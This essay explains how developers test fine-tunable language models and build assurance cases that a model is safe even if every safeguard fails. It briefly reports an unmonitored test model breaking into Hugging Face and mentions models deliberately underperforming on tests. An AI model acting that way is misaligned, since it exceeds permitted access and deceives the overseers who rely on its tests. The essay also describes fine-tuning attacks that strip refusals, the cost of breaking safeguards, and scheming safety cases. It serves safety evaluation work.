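# Testing fine-tunable AI models before release, and arguing that they are safe even if every safeguard fails

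## What fine-tuning access changes for safety testing

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, such as a request for help with a weapon. Before release, companies test the finished model for safety, often by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses.

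Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It changes the model's weights, so it can change anything the model learned in earlier training, including refusals. When outsiders can fine-tune a model, the version a customer uses may differ from the version the developer tested, and good test results may not carry over. The developer then has to decide what to test and what to show if it cannot count on its safeguards surviving fine-tuning.

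Customers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example prompts with the answers they want. Google Cloud, Google's business computing service, describes this training as adjusting the weights to shrink the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely.

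Both cost far less than pretraining. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) point to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of numbers in place of the full weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trained values roughly ten-thousandfold with little apparent loss of performance. They also note that cheap fine-tuning has benefits, since it lets small groups adapt models to minority languages and academic laboratories need it to study how models work.

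### Downloadable weights and hosted services

Outsiders can get fine-tuning access in two ways. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, train it and run it privately. Alternatively, the developer or a cloud company can keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, the host trains a separate version of the model on it, and the customer sends requests to that version over the internet.

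A host sees the training data before training starts and can reject it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI screened uploaded data for harmful content, as did Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from Anthropic, but Google's Vertex AI did not. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes experiments on two older models in which even popular, entirely benign datasets weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. A host therefore cannot infer that a model is safe because it found nothing wrong with the training data, and better filters alone may not solve this problem.

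The host also sees customers' prompts to the fine-tuned model and its responses, so it can filter the responses and watch for misuse. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) say in *Illusory Safety* that a simple response filter would have blocked their own attacks on hosted models, but that they know of no method that guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments.

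Monitoring works as a safeguard only if the host has turned it on. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The test was internal and involved no customer fine-tuning, but any host decides how closely to watch a model partly by estimating its capability, so a poor estimate weakens the monitoring.

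If monitoring reveals misuse, a host can close the customer's account or withdraw the model altogether. OpenAI's public retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of its o4-mini model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models but reserves the right to give less for safety reasons.

A developer that publishes weights has none of these powers over downloaded copies, and it cannot recall them. Users train on their own machines, so no company screens their data, keeps logs of their requests or can close their accounts. Stanford HAI concluded that hosted fine-tuning makes the risks of closed models more like those of open ones. That seems right for refusals, since training can weaken them by either route. It is less true of what happens after training, because a host can still notice a problem and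 act.

### Willingness and ability

Whether a model complies with a request is separate from whether it can carry the request out. These properties are usually called willingness and ability, and refusal tests measure willingness. The terms don't imply that the model has intentions.

Suppose a developer trains two models to refuse every question about baking. Model A's pretraining data included thousands of cookbooks, and Model B's included none. A tester sends each model 200 questions about cakes, and both refuse all of them. A customer then fine-tunes both models on a few dozen baking questions with answers. Both now answer baking questions equally readily, but Model A's recipes work, while cakes baked from Model B's recipes collapse.

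A little arithmetic shows why the test could not tell them apart. Let *c* be the share of requests that a model answers and *q* the share of those answers that are correct. The share of requests that yield useful help is then

*h* = *c* × *q*.

Before fine-tuning, *c* is zero for both models, so *h* is zero whatever the value of *q*. If fine-tuning raises *c* to 1 and leaves *q* unchanged, *h* rises to *q*, which might be 0.9 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B. For the same reason, testing the released version can give a misleading measure of ability. If a tester gives Model A an exam on baking, it will score zero because it refuses to answer, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it doesn't know the answers. Measuring *q* requires a version that complies with every request, which developers call a helpful-only model.

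Fine-tuning can also change *q*. Clumsy training may lower *q* by damaging the model's general competence. More worryingly for a tester, a customer could raise *q* by training Model B on the missing cookbooks. Chan and colleagues stress that fine-tuning lets people add capabilities to a downloaded model without paying for pretraining. A test of the model's existing knowledge, with refusals removed, would miss an ability that an attacker could add later at modest cost.

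Research on attacks has focused on *c*. Murphy and colleagues removed most refusals from every model they attacked, but their scoring system rated whether answers were specific and convincing, not whether they were correct. They acknowledge this limit and argue that if every attacked model will help with anything, the key question is how capable it is. They say this is hard to answer because researchers cannot try out severe harms in the real world, and a detailed public test of dangerous skills could itself serve as a set of instructions.

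### The FAR.AI recommendation

*Jailbreak-Tuning*, a paper from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, recommends that AI companies carry out extensive capabilities-focused red-teaming before releasing any fine-tunable model. This is adversarial testing of what the model can do for an attacker. The paper also recommends that companies write a formal assurance case, a structured argument with evidence, showing that the model cannot be used to cause severe harm "even in the likely event of total safeguard failure".

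*Illusory Safety*, an earlier progress report from the same group, recommends that developers evaluate a model both before and after safety training. It also recommends attacking the model in many ways, including fine-tuning, to find where each layer of protection fails. Developers should assess the risk on the assumption that the model will assist with any request at its full capability. Anyone who releases a fine-tunable model should therefore plan as if they were also releasing its "evil twin", the group's term for an equally capable copy with no restrictions.

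The assurance case turns the test results into a claim that others can dispute. A low score on a biology exam measures only how the model did on that exam. To support the recommendation's conclusion, the developer must also argue that the exam resembles the real task, that the testers tried hard enough, and that an attacker with more time would not do much better.

This standard is demanding because the developer may not count any safeguard in its favour. The assumption that every safeguard fails is nearly true for published weights, at least against a competent attacker. It is more pessimistic for a hosted service, because the host's filters, its logs and its power to withdraw the model would all have to fail together. Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI apply the standard to both cases, and conclude that without better defences against fine-tuning, developers cannot safely deploy models with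 sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A developer that cannot argue that its model is safe without safeguards would have to withhold fine-tuning access or release a weaker model.

### What counts as severe harm

The recommendation doesn't define "severe harm", but an argument that a model cannot cause it needs a standard to be judged against. Developers set such standards with capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer regards it as a serious danger. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

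A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. New kinds of weapon belong under "Critical". OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach "High" while adding little to what other companies' models already offer. The threshold therefore does not by itself measure marginal risk, the extra danger that one release brings.

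Because the threshold describes what a model is able to do, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available supporting software. It also matches the testing to the access attackers will have, for example by including fine-tuning when it plans to release the weights. Enabling fine-tuning for an existing model can trigger a new assessment. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do.

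OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model above its "High" threshold. Its framework sketches three claims that could show the safeguards work against malicious users: the model's refusals hold up under attack, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out monitoring and trusted access. The first claim would then require refusals that survive further training, and Murphy and colleagues report that nobody has yet proved any method of building them robust. The safety argument for an open-weight release therefore has to rest almost entirely on the finding that the model falls below the threshold.

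In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Within months, it was treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The definitions may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

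### Which models outsiders can fine-tune in late 2026

The strongest closed models that customers can fine-tune are much less capable than the strongest they can use. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to a participant in a May 2026 developer forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the company still offered supervised fine-tuning for variants of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini only. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations new to fine-tuning from starting jobs, and in July it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Because o4-mini was due to be withdrawn in October, GPT-4.1 and its smaller variant were the main models left for active customers.

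Those customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4.1 models and every fine-tuned version of them. OpenAI gives no safety reason in the timetable, so it is weak evidence that the company judged the risk too high. The timetable covers only OpenAI's self-serve platform. In 2024, Stanford HAI listed Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that offered or planned to offer fine-tuning.

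In September 2025, Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among its strongest models, for supervised fine-tuning. By April 2026, a customer had asked on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do when Gemini 2.5 Pro shut down that June, since no Gemini 3 model yet supported the method. Unless Google has since added fine-tuning for a Gemini 3 model or postponed the shutdown, its customers too can fine-tune only weaker or older models. The strongest fine-tunable Anthropic model that Murphy and colleagues found in July 2025 was Claude 3 Haiku, an already old and small model available through Amazon's Bedrock.

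Open-weight models have no comparable closing date. The main families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models, and users can apply supervised or reinforcement methods to any of them with their own software. Cloud companies also sell fine-tuning for such models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, for example, covers Llama 3.1, and customers can train all the weights or use low-rank adaptation. A cloud company may screen the training data, but a customer whose data it rejects can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

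## How an assurance case argues that a model is not capable enough to cause severe harm

Assurance cases come from industries in which one failure can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Aviation, rail and offshore energy have also used them, usually calling them safety cases. The regulations behind them tend to set a goal, rather than prescribe details such as the thickness of a pipe, and leave the operator to argue that its system meets that goal in the setting where it will run. Frontier AI has hardly any prescriptive rules, so a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to construct the argument as well as run the tests.

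### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram so that reviewers can see what supports each statement. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which they consider easier for newcomers than the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation. A claim is a statement about the world that someone could dispute. Claims at the top of the diagram are broad, and those at the bottom are specific enough to check against evidence such as test results, expert opinions or development records. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the narrower claims beneath it.

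The developer of Model B, the model from the previous section whose cakes collapse, might claim that the model cannot help anyone bake a good cake. The developer could argue for this by decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. Here the parts are that the model cannot write a working recipe and that it cannot tell a baker why a cake went wrong. Together they support the claim only if there is no other way to help a baker, and the developer has to state that assumption as a side-claim.

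The developer cannot check every recipe the model might write, so it uses substitution, replacing the claim about recipes in general with one about something similar that it can measure, such as the model's score on fifty test recipes. This step also needs a side-claim that the fifty recipes and the test conditions resemble what a real baker would ask for.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. For example, a test in English might miss what the model learned about baking from French web forums. The developer can answer this defeater by repeating the test in French. If the developer can't answer a defeater, it should record the remaining doubt, and someone with the authority should decide whether to accept it.

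### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards, because it is not capable enough. They did not write it for a particular model. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understand fairly well how they cause harm, and they argued from inability because that is the simplest argument to make.

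The top-level claim, called the objective, is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable probability of disaster, and they thought a figure would make the method look more rigorous than it is. A complete case would split the objective into separate branches for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the model. It would also need a side-claim that the branches cover every major risk and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the cyber branch and omits the side-claim.

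That branch divides into conventional attacks, which use techniques defenders have already seen, and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.

The template sorts attackers into seven tiers of skill. The lowest tier is people with no technical background, such as a disgruntled worker. The second is technical non-experts, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. The third is cybersecurity apprentices, who have one to three years of professional experience, and the fourth is practitioners, who have three to ten. The fifth is experts, and the top two are two grades of nation state. Attackers in the first four tiers have a budget of at most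 $1,000, while the best-resourced states can spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation that lasts years. The model counts as uplifting an attacker if it lets them perform like someone from a higher tier.

This definition misses some dangers. A practitioner who launches fifty attacks in the time one used to take, but works at the same level as before, has not changed tier. Goemans and colleagues say future work should cover attacks of greater scale or frequency, and attacks by an AI system acting on its own, which they called speculative in 2024. Leaving out autonomous attacks has become hard to justify since July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test.

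A developer cannot test every combination of attacker, method and target, so the template starts with the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. The argument is that a model that cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice probably cannot do anything more worrying. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that difficulty forms a single scale. An expert can feed a model well-chosen pieces of a problem, spot its mistakes and build software around it, so a model that is useless to a beginner might still save an expert weeks. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with the model. The choice of risk models therefore needs its own support, such as outside review. Governments may have to help, because some attack methods are secret.

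The developer cannot attack a real power grid to see whether the model helps, so it uses proxy tasks. In the template, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Marking is simple, because the solver either finds the string or does not. To interpret a score, the developer needs to know how well people from each tier do on the same exercises without the model. If non-experts with a search engine solve few of them and apprentices solve many, the developer can set a threshold between the two groups' scores.

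This step depends on the side-claims that a model failing the exercises would also fail in reality, and that the threshold is in the right place. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a model may choose exercises it does badly on.

The developer then chooses whether the model will attempt the tasks alone, with hints from an evaluator, or by assisting human participants. Trials with people most directly measure how much the model helps a novice, but they are expensive, and volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination. Automated runs better represent an attacker who builds an agent. For each setting, the developer claims that the model scored below the threshold and offers the results as evidence.

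A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if evaluators made little effort to elicit it, so the developer must also claim that the evaluators elicited as much ability as the attacker in the risk model could. The template allows limited elicitation when the attacker is weak, but when the attacker is strong, evaluators should add tools, refine their prompts and fine-tune the model until further effort brings little gain. A model might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues consider this less relevant when the concern is human misuse.

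Developers cannot test for attack methods that nobody has thought of, so the template treats novel attacks differently. It relies on evidence that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, will revise the case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. The two defeaters Goemans and colleagues name are that harm may arrive faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues object to the form of this branch, because it links the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks directly to evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

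This branch becomes much weaker once the weights are public. The developer can still watch for new attacks and revise its case, but it can no longer recall the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that an open release may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. The claim about novel attacks would have to rest on something the developer knows before release, such as that the model's ability is far below the danger threshold.

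### Why only inability survives total safeguard failure

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four groups and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

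Control arguments rely on measures around the model, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. Clymer and colleagues require secured weights for these arguments, so a developer that publishes the weights cannot use them. A company that hosts the model still has such measures, but it cannot rely on them in an argument that assumes every safeguard fails.

Trustworthiness arguments rely on the model's own behaviour, such as following the developer's rules and resisting attempts to trick it into breaking them. This means claiming that *c*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, stays near zero, but an attacker can raise *c* by fine-tuning the model.

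A deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the model is safe. Fine-tuning the model doesn't make the adviser less credible, but the adviser must have reasons for its judgement. If it judges the model safe because the model is under control or behaves well, those reasons no longer hold when the safeguards fail. If it judges the model safe because the model is incapable of causing severe harm, the case still depends on an inability argument.

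Clymer and colleagues count a model as unable to cause severe harm only if it could not do so in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. An inability argument therefore still holds if every safeguard fails. Clymer and colleagues rate these arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. For instance, a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

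*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) likewise expects early cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely mainly on other arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the warning to control arguments, which also require a model's capabilities to lie below some threshold, and concludes that sufficiently advanced systems will need trustworthiness arguments. Only developers that keep their models closed can change arguments in this way, unless someone invents safeguards that survive further training. A developer that publishes weights could still argue, separately from inability, that the marginal risk is small because attackers already have similar tools.

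### The added claim about fine-tuning

The Goemans template treats fine-tuning as one of several techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. When outsiders can fine-tune the model, the assurance case needs a separate claim that the red team's fine-tuned version is at least as capable as any version a realistic attacker could make. The developer needs this claim because the attacker will use a version that does not exist at the time of testing.

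Let *s*(*v*) be the score of version *v* on the proxy tasks, let *r* be the red team's version, and let *A* be the set of versions that realistic attackers could make. The claim is then

*s*(*r*) ≥ *s*(*v*) for every *v* in *A*.

If this holds and *r* scores below the danger threshold *T*, then every version in *A* also scores below *T*. The developer does not need to test those versions or even know what they are.

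In this strict form, the claim is hard to defend, because some attacker may have better data or more time than the red team. A weaker form allows for a gap *d*, so that no attacker's version beats the red team's by more than *d*. The developer then has to show that

*s*(*r*) + *d* < *T*.

Clymer and colleagues call the gap between a model's ability and the dangerous level a margin of safety, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. Their standard inability argument also claims that the model stays incapable when people modify it after release, and that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users. The added claim follows naturally from these two.

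The testing a case requires depends on who counts as a realistic attacker. Goemans and colleagues match the elicitation effort to the attacker in the risk model, so a case about non-experts with $1,000 would need only modest effort. That is too lenient for public weights, because a skilled group could fine-tune the model and post the result online for non-experts to download. The set *A* must therefore include versions made by anyone who might share them. The set is smaller for a hosted service, since customers can use only the training methods that the host offers.

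There is no settled rule for how hard the red team should try. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider requiring the red team to make more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for quality, but judge this probably too conservative to be a good use of resources. This requirement seems more reasonable for published weights, because a developer that underestimates the attacker cannot withdraw the model.

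Clymer and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations is the best current method for showing that a model lacks a capability. They consider a failed attempt to elicit the capability with reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning does not directly encourage a model to explore intelligently. Attackers can use either method, so a red team should try both. A later section describes OpenAI's experiments on its gpt-oss models, which are directly relevant to how the two methods compare.

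### A worked case for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a language model called Wren. The model and the figures below are invented. Each row of the table gives a claim, the evidence for it and one defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishing Wren poses no unacceptable risk of severe harm through cyberattacks, even if every safeguard fails. | Claims 2 to 5. | Someone may invent a kind of attack that the other claims do not cover. |
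| 2. The easiest route to such harm is for a technical non-expert to use Wren against infrastructure. | Outside specialists compared twelve risk models and ranked this one as the least demanding. | Wren may save experts time even if it cannot help beginners. |
| 3. Any version of Wren that opened this route would solve at least 30% of a set of capture-the-flag exercises. | In a trial without Wren, non-experts solved 12% of the exercises and apprentices solved 40%. | A model that is poor at exercises may be more useful against real systems. |
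| 4. The red team's fine-tuned version solves less than 30%. | It solved 14 exercises out of 100. | It might have done better on a different hundred exercises. |
| 5. No realistic attacker could make a version that beats the red team's by more than 10 percentage points. | Three teams trained Wren separately, and their best scores were within 4 points of one another. | An attacker may have better data, or may find a better training method next year. |

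The red team's version scored 14%, and the allowance for better attackers raises that to 24%, below the threshold of 30%. The defeater to claim 4 changes this result. If the hundred exercises are a random sample of the relevant kind, a score of 14 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding the 10-point allowance gives 32%, which is over the threshold.

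The company could answer this defeater with a larger test. If the model solved 56 exercises out of 400, its score would still be 14%, but the upper limit would fall to about 18%. With the allowance, the total would be 28%, just below the threshold.

More testing of this kind would not answer the other defeaters. For claim 2, the company could write a second risk model about practitioners, with its own threshold. For claim 3, it could ask specialists to build a realistic copy of an infrastructure network and compare Wren's performance there with its score on the exercises. The defeater to claim 5 is harder to remove. Goemans and colleagues note that a nation state may hold private data on vulnerabilities that evaluators lack, and they propose more cautious thresholds in response. The defeater to claim 1 also remains, because the company could not withdraw Wren after publishing it. Someone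 at the company would have to explicitly accept both doubts or decide not to publish.

The table also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could instead give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of claims 2 to 5. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 80% if they are not. The remaining 19% or 20% is the chance that the argument has a false step. The chance of a disaster could be lower, because Wren could be harmless even if the argument is wrong. Still, the company could not use this case alone to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

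### Aiming the red team at the assumptions

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a four-step procedure for finding flaws in an assurance case. The developer starts with the written case, identifies the key assumptions it depends on, and runs tests to find where those assumptions fail. If any do, the developer decides whether the case is still adequate or the weakness needs more work.

Shah and colleagues wrote the procedure for models that have dangerous capabilities and rely on safeguards. A typical assumption would be that the company's classifiers detect when a user seeks help with part of a weapon, and the red team would look for requests the classifiers miss. The procedure needs only modest changes for an inability case, because Shah and colleagues already treat a dangerous-capability test as the special case of a red-team test with no safeguards to overcome.

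For Wren, the company might ask a fourth team to challenge claim 5, giving it a month and training data that the other teams did not have. Suppose the team's version solved 25% of the exercises, 11 points more than the original version. Claim 5 would then be false, and the company could no longer use an allowance of 10 points. It would have to estimate a larger allowance and repeat the calculation, even though an ordinary evaluation would count 25% as a pass because it is below 30%. The procedure can therefore reveal a flaw in the case before any test produces a dangerous score.

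Real attackers may put in far more effort than the company's testers. Shah and colleagues compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. In an inability case, the red team might get the developer's own training code, copies of the model from earlier in its training and plenty of computing power. Shah and colleagues also recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. For the same reason, people who did not choose Wren's proxy tasks should also look for faults in them.

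### Criticism of assurance cases

The company that wants to release a model usually also writes the case for releasing it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion one already favours. The problem is well known in older industries. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already made. Clymer and colleagues cite a related complaint from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that evaluators may not notice.

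Clymer and colleagues report a similar concern in Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod MR2 aircraft. Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both kinds of case. Independent experts would write a risk case against the AI system, and the regulator would weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial.

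Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the designers of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history is a reason to be cautious about abandoning safety cases, but it is less relevant to whether an opposing case written by outsiders can expose mistakes.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Scheming is a different danger from misuse, but this case too used poor results on proxy tasks as evidence that the model lacked an ability. According to the case, a model could cause severe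 harm by scheming only if it combined the stealth of the most skilled humans with an awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The reviewers wrote three opposing cases and looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody involved had acted stealthily. The reviewers took this as evidence that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as a mark of severe harm. They had to choose a figure because the original case did not define "severe harm".

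The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a deployment with very high stakes. This objection is serious for fine-tunable models, since an inability case rests mostly on such tests.

The review recommends adding evidence about how the developer and its organisation work. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because they did not crash in tests. A language model's developer might, for example, remove hazardous material from the pretraining data. This would help explain why the model lacks dangerous capabilities, though an attacker might restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning.

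The reviewers also defend the case, calling it unusually explicit and attributing its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether Google had used it in a deployment decision or written it as research. Goemans and colleagues argued in 2024 that even an imperfect case is useful because it exposes points of disagreement. The review supports this argument, since the reviewers could challenge the premise about stealth only because Google DeepMind had written it down.

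Some AI researchers doubt that developers should write such cases at all, and Feakins and colleagues report two of their objections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing as soon as it had one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues partly agree with Greenblatt, and think his complaint is similar to their own criticism of the cases AI researchers have written so far. They think Bowen and colleagues misread what Britain's Ministry of Defence requires. They say that in established practice, engineers gather evidence about risk throughout development and keep reassessing the system until they retire it.

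This is a good answer for an aircraft, which its operator can modify or ground. It is less convincing for published weights. The developer can keep testing after release, but the results can help only with its next model. Bowen and colleagues' worry is more serious here because an assurance case made after release day can't affect whether the model becomes public.

A newer concern is that a well-written case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing a good case used to demonstrate the writer's understanding. AI tools can now produce coherent documents without it, and the pressure to release models quickly leaves less time for scrutiny. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a deployment sign a statement of their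 own understanding, backed by evidence that they can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but no one has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests would catch an executive who had only skimmed the case.

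## How the argument differs when the developer can withdraw access

The company in the Wren example could not take its model back after publishing it, so its case had to show that the model was incapable of severe harm. A company that keeps Wren on its own servers can instead concede that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, and argue that if they fail, it will notice and cut off access before much harm can follow.

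An argument that relies on the developer's power to withdraw a model does not meet FAR.AI's standard, which assumes that every safeguard fails. The power to withdraw is itself a safeguard. The argument holds even if refusals and filters fail completely, but only if the developer can still detect the failure and act on it.

### Measuring how long safeguards delay an attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument for a hypothetical AI assistant that customers use over the internet. The developer cannot make an inability argument, because without safeguards the assistant could meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

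The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers check every request and response. The developer also verifies customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report ways around the safeguards. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered weaknesses.

To test the safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer, and records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of work. The result is a curve showing how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, rather than the single percentage an ordinary refusal test produces.

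Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to regain access. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. To make sure testers try hard, the developer uses people who hold no shares in the company and pays contractors bonuses for breaking the safeguards.

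Researchers have begun to publish figures of this kind. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to defeat some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system tested still failed. Seven hours adds little to an attempt that lasts at least two weeks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no general method of defeating Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. That is under half the novice's maximum budget, so the result does not show that a novice could not afford to defeat the strongest safeguards.

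### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

The developer next has to work out whether the extra effort would make novices give up. Clymer and colleagues do this with an uplift model, which compares the expected harm with the assistant to the expected harm without it. Specialists estimate several of its inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year;
- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt;
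- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long novices are willing to work on an attempt;
- *n*(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant.

Tests of the unprotected model help the developer estimate *u*(*t*), the chance of success with that model, and *m*, the number of useful requests a novice makes per day. The red team's results give *E*(*k*), the total time needed to get around the safeguards for *k* requests.

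The model assumes that safeguards slow a novice down without otherwise changing what the novice does. If *g*(*t*) is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, then

*g*(*k*/*m* + *E*(*k*)) = *u*(*k*/*m*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice makes 5 requests a day and has a 4% chance of success after 100 requests. Making 100 requests takes 20 days with the unprotected assistant, and 60 if getting around the safeguards adds 40 days. Suppose also that 30% of novices would keep going for 20 days, but only 3% for 60. Safeguards that only delay novices would then still cut the number who reach 100 requests by a factor of ten.

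Averaging over how long novices persist gives the annual uplift:

*U* = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*g*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*.

(The paper's own formula for the risk without an assistant contains *u* where its definitions call for *n*, apparently a misprint.)

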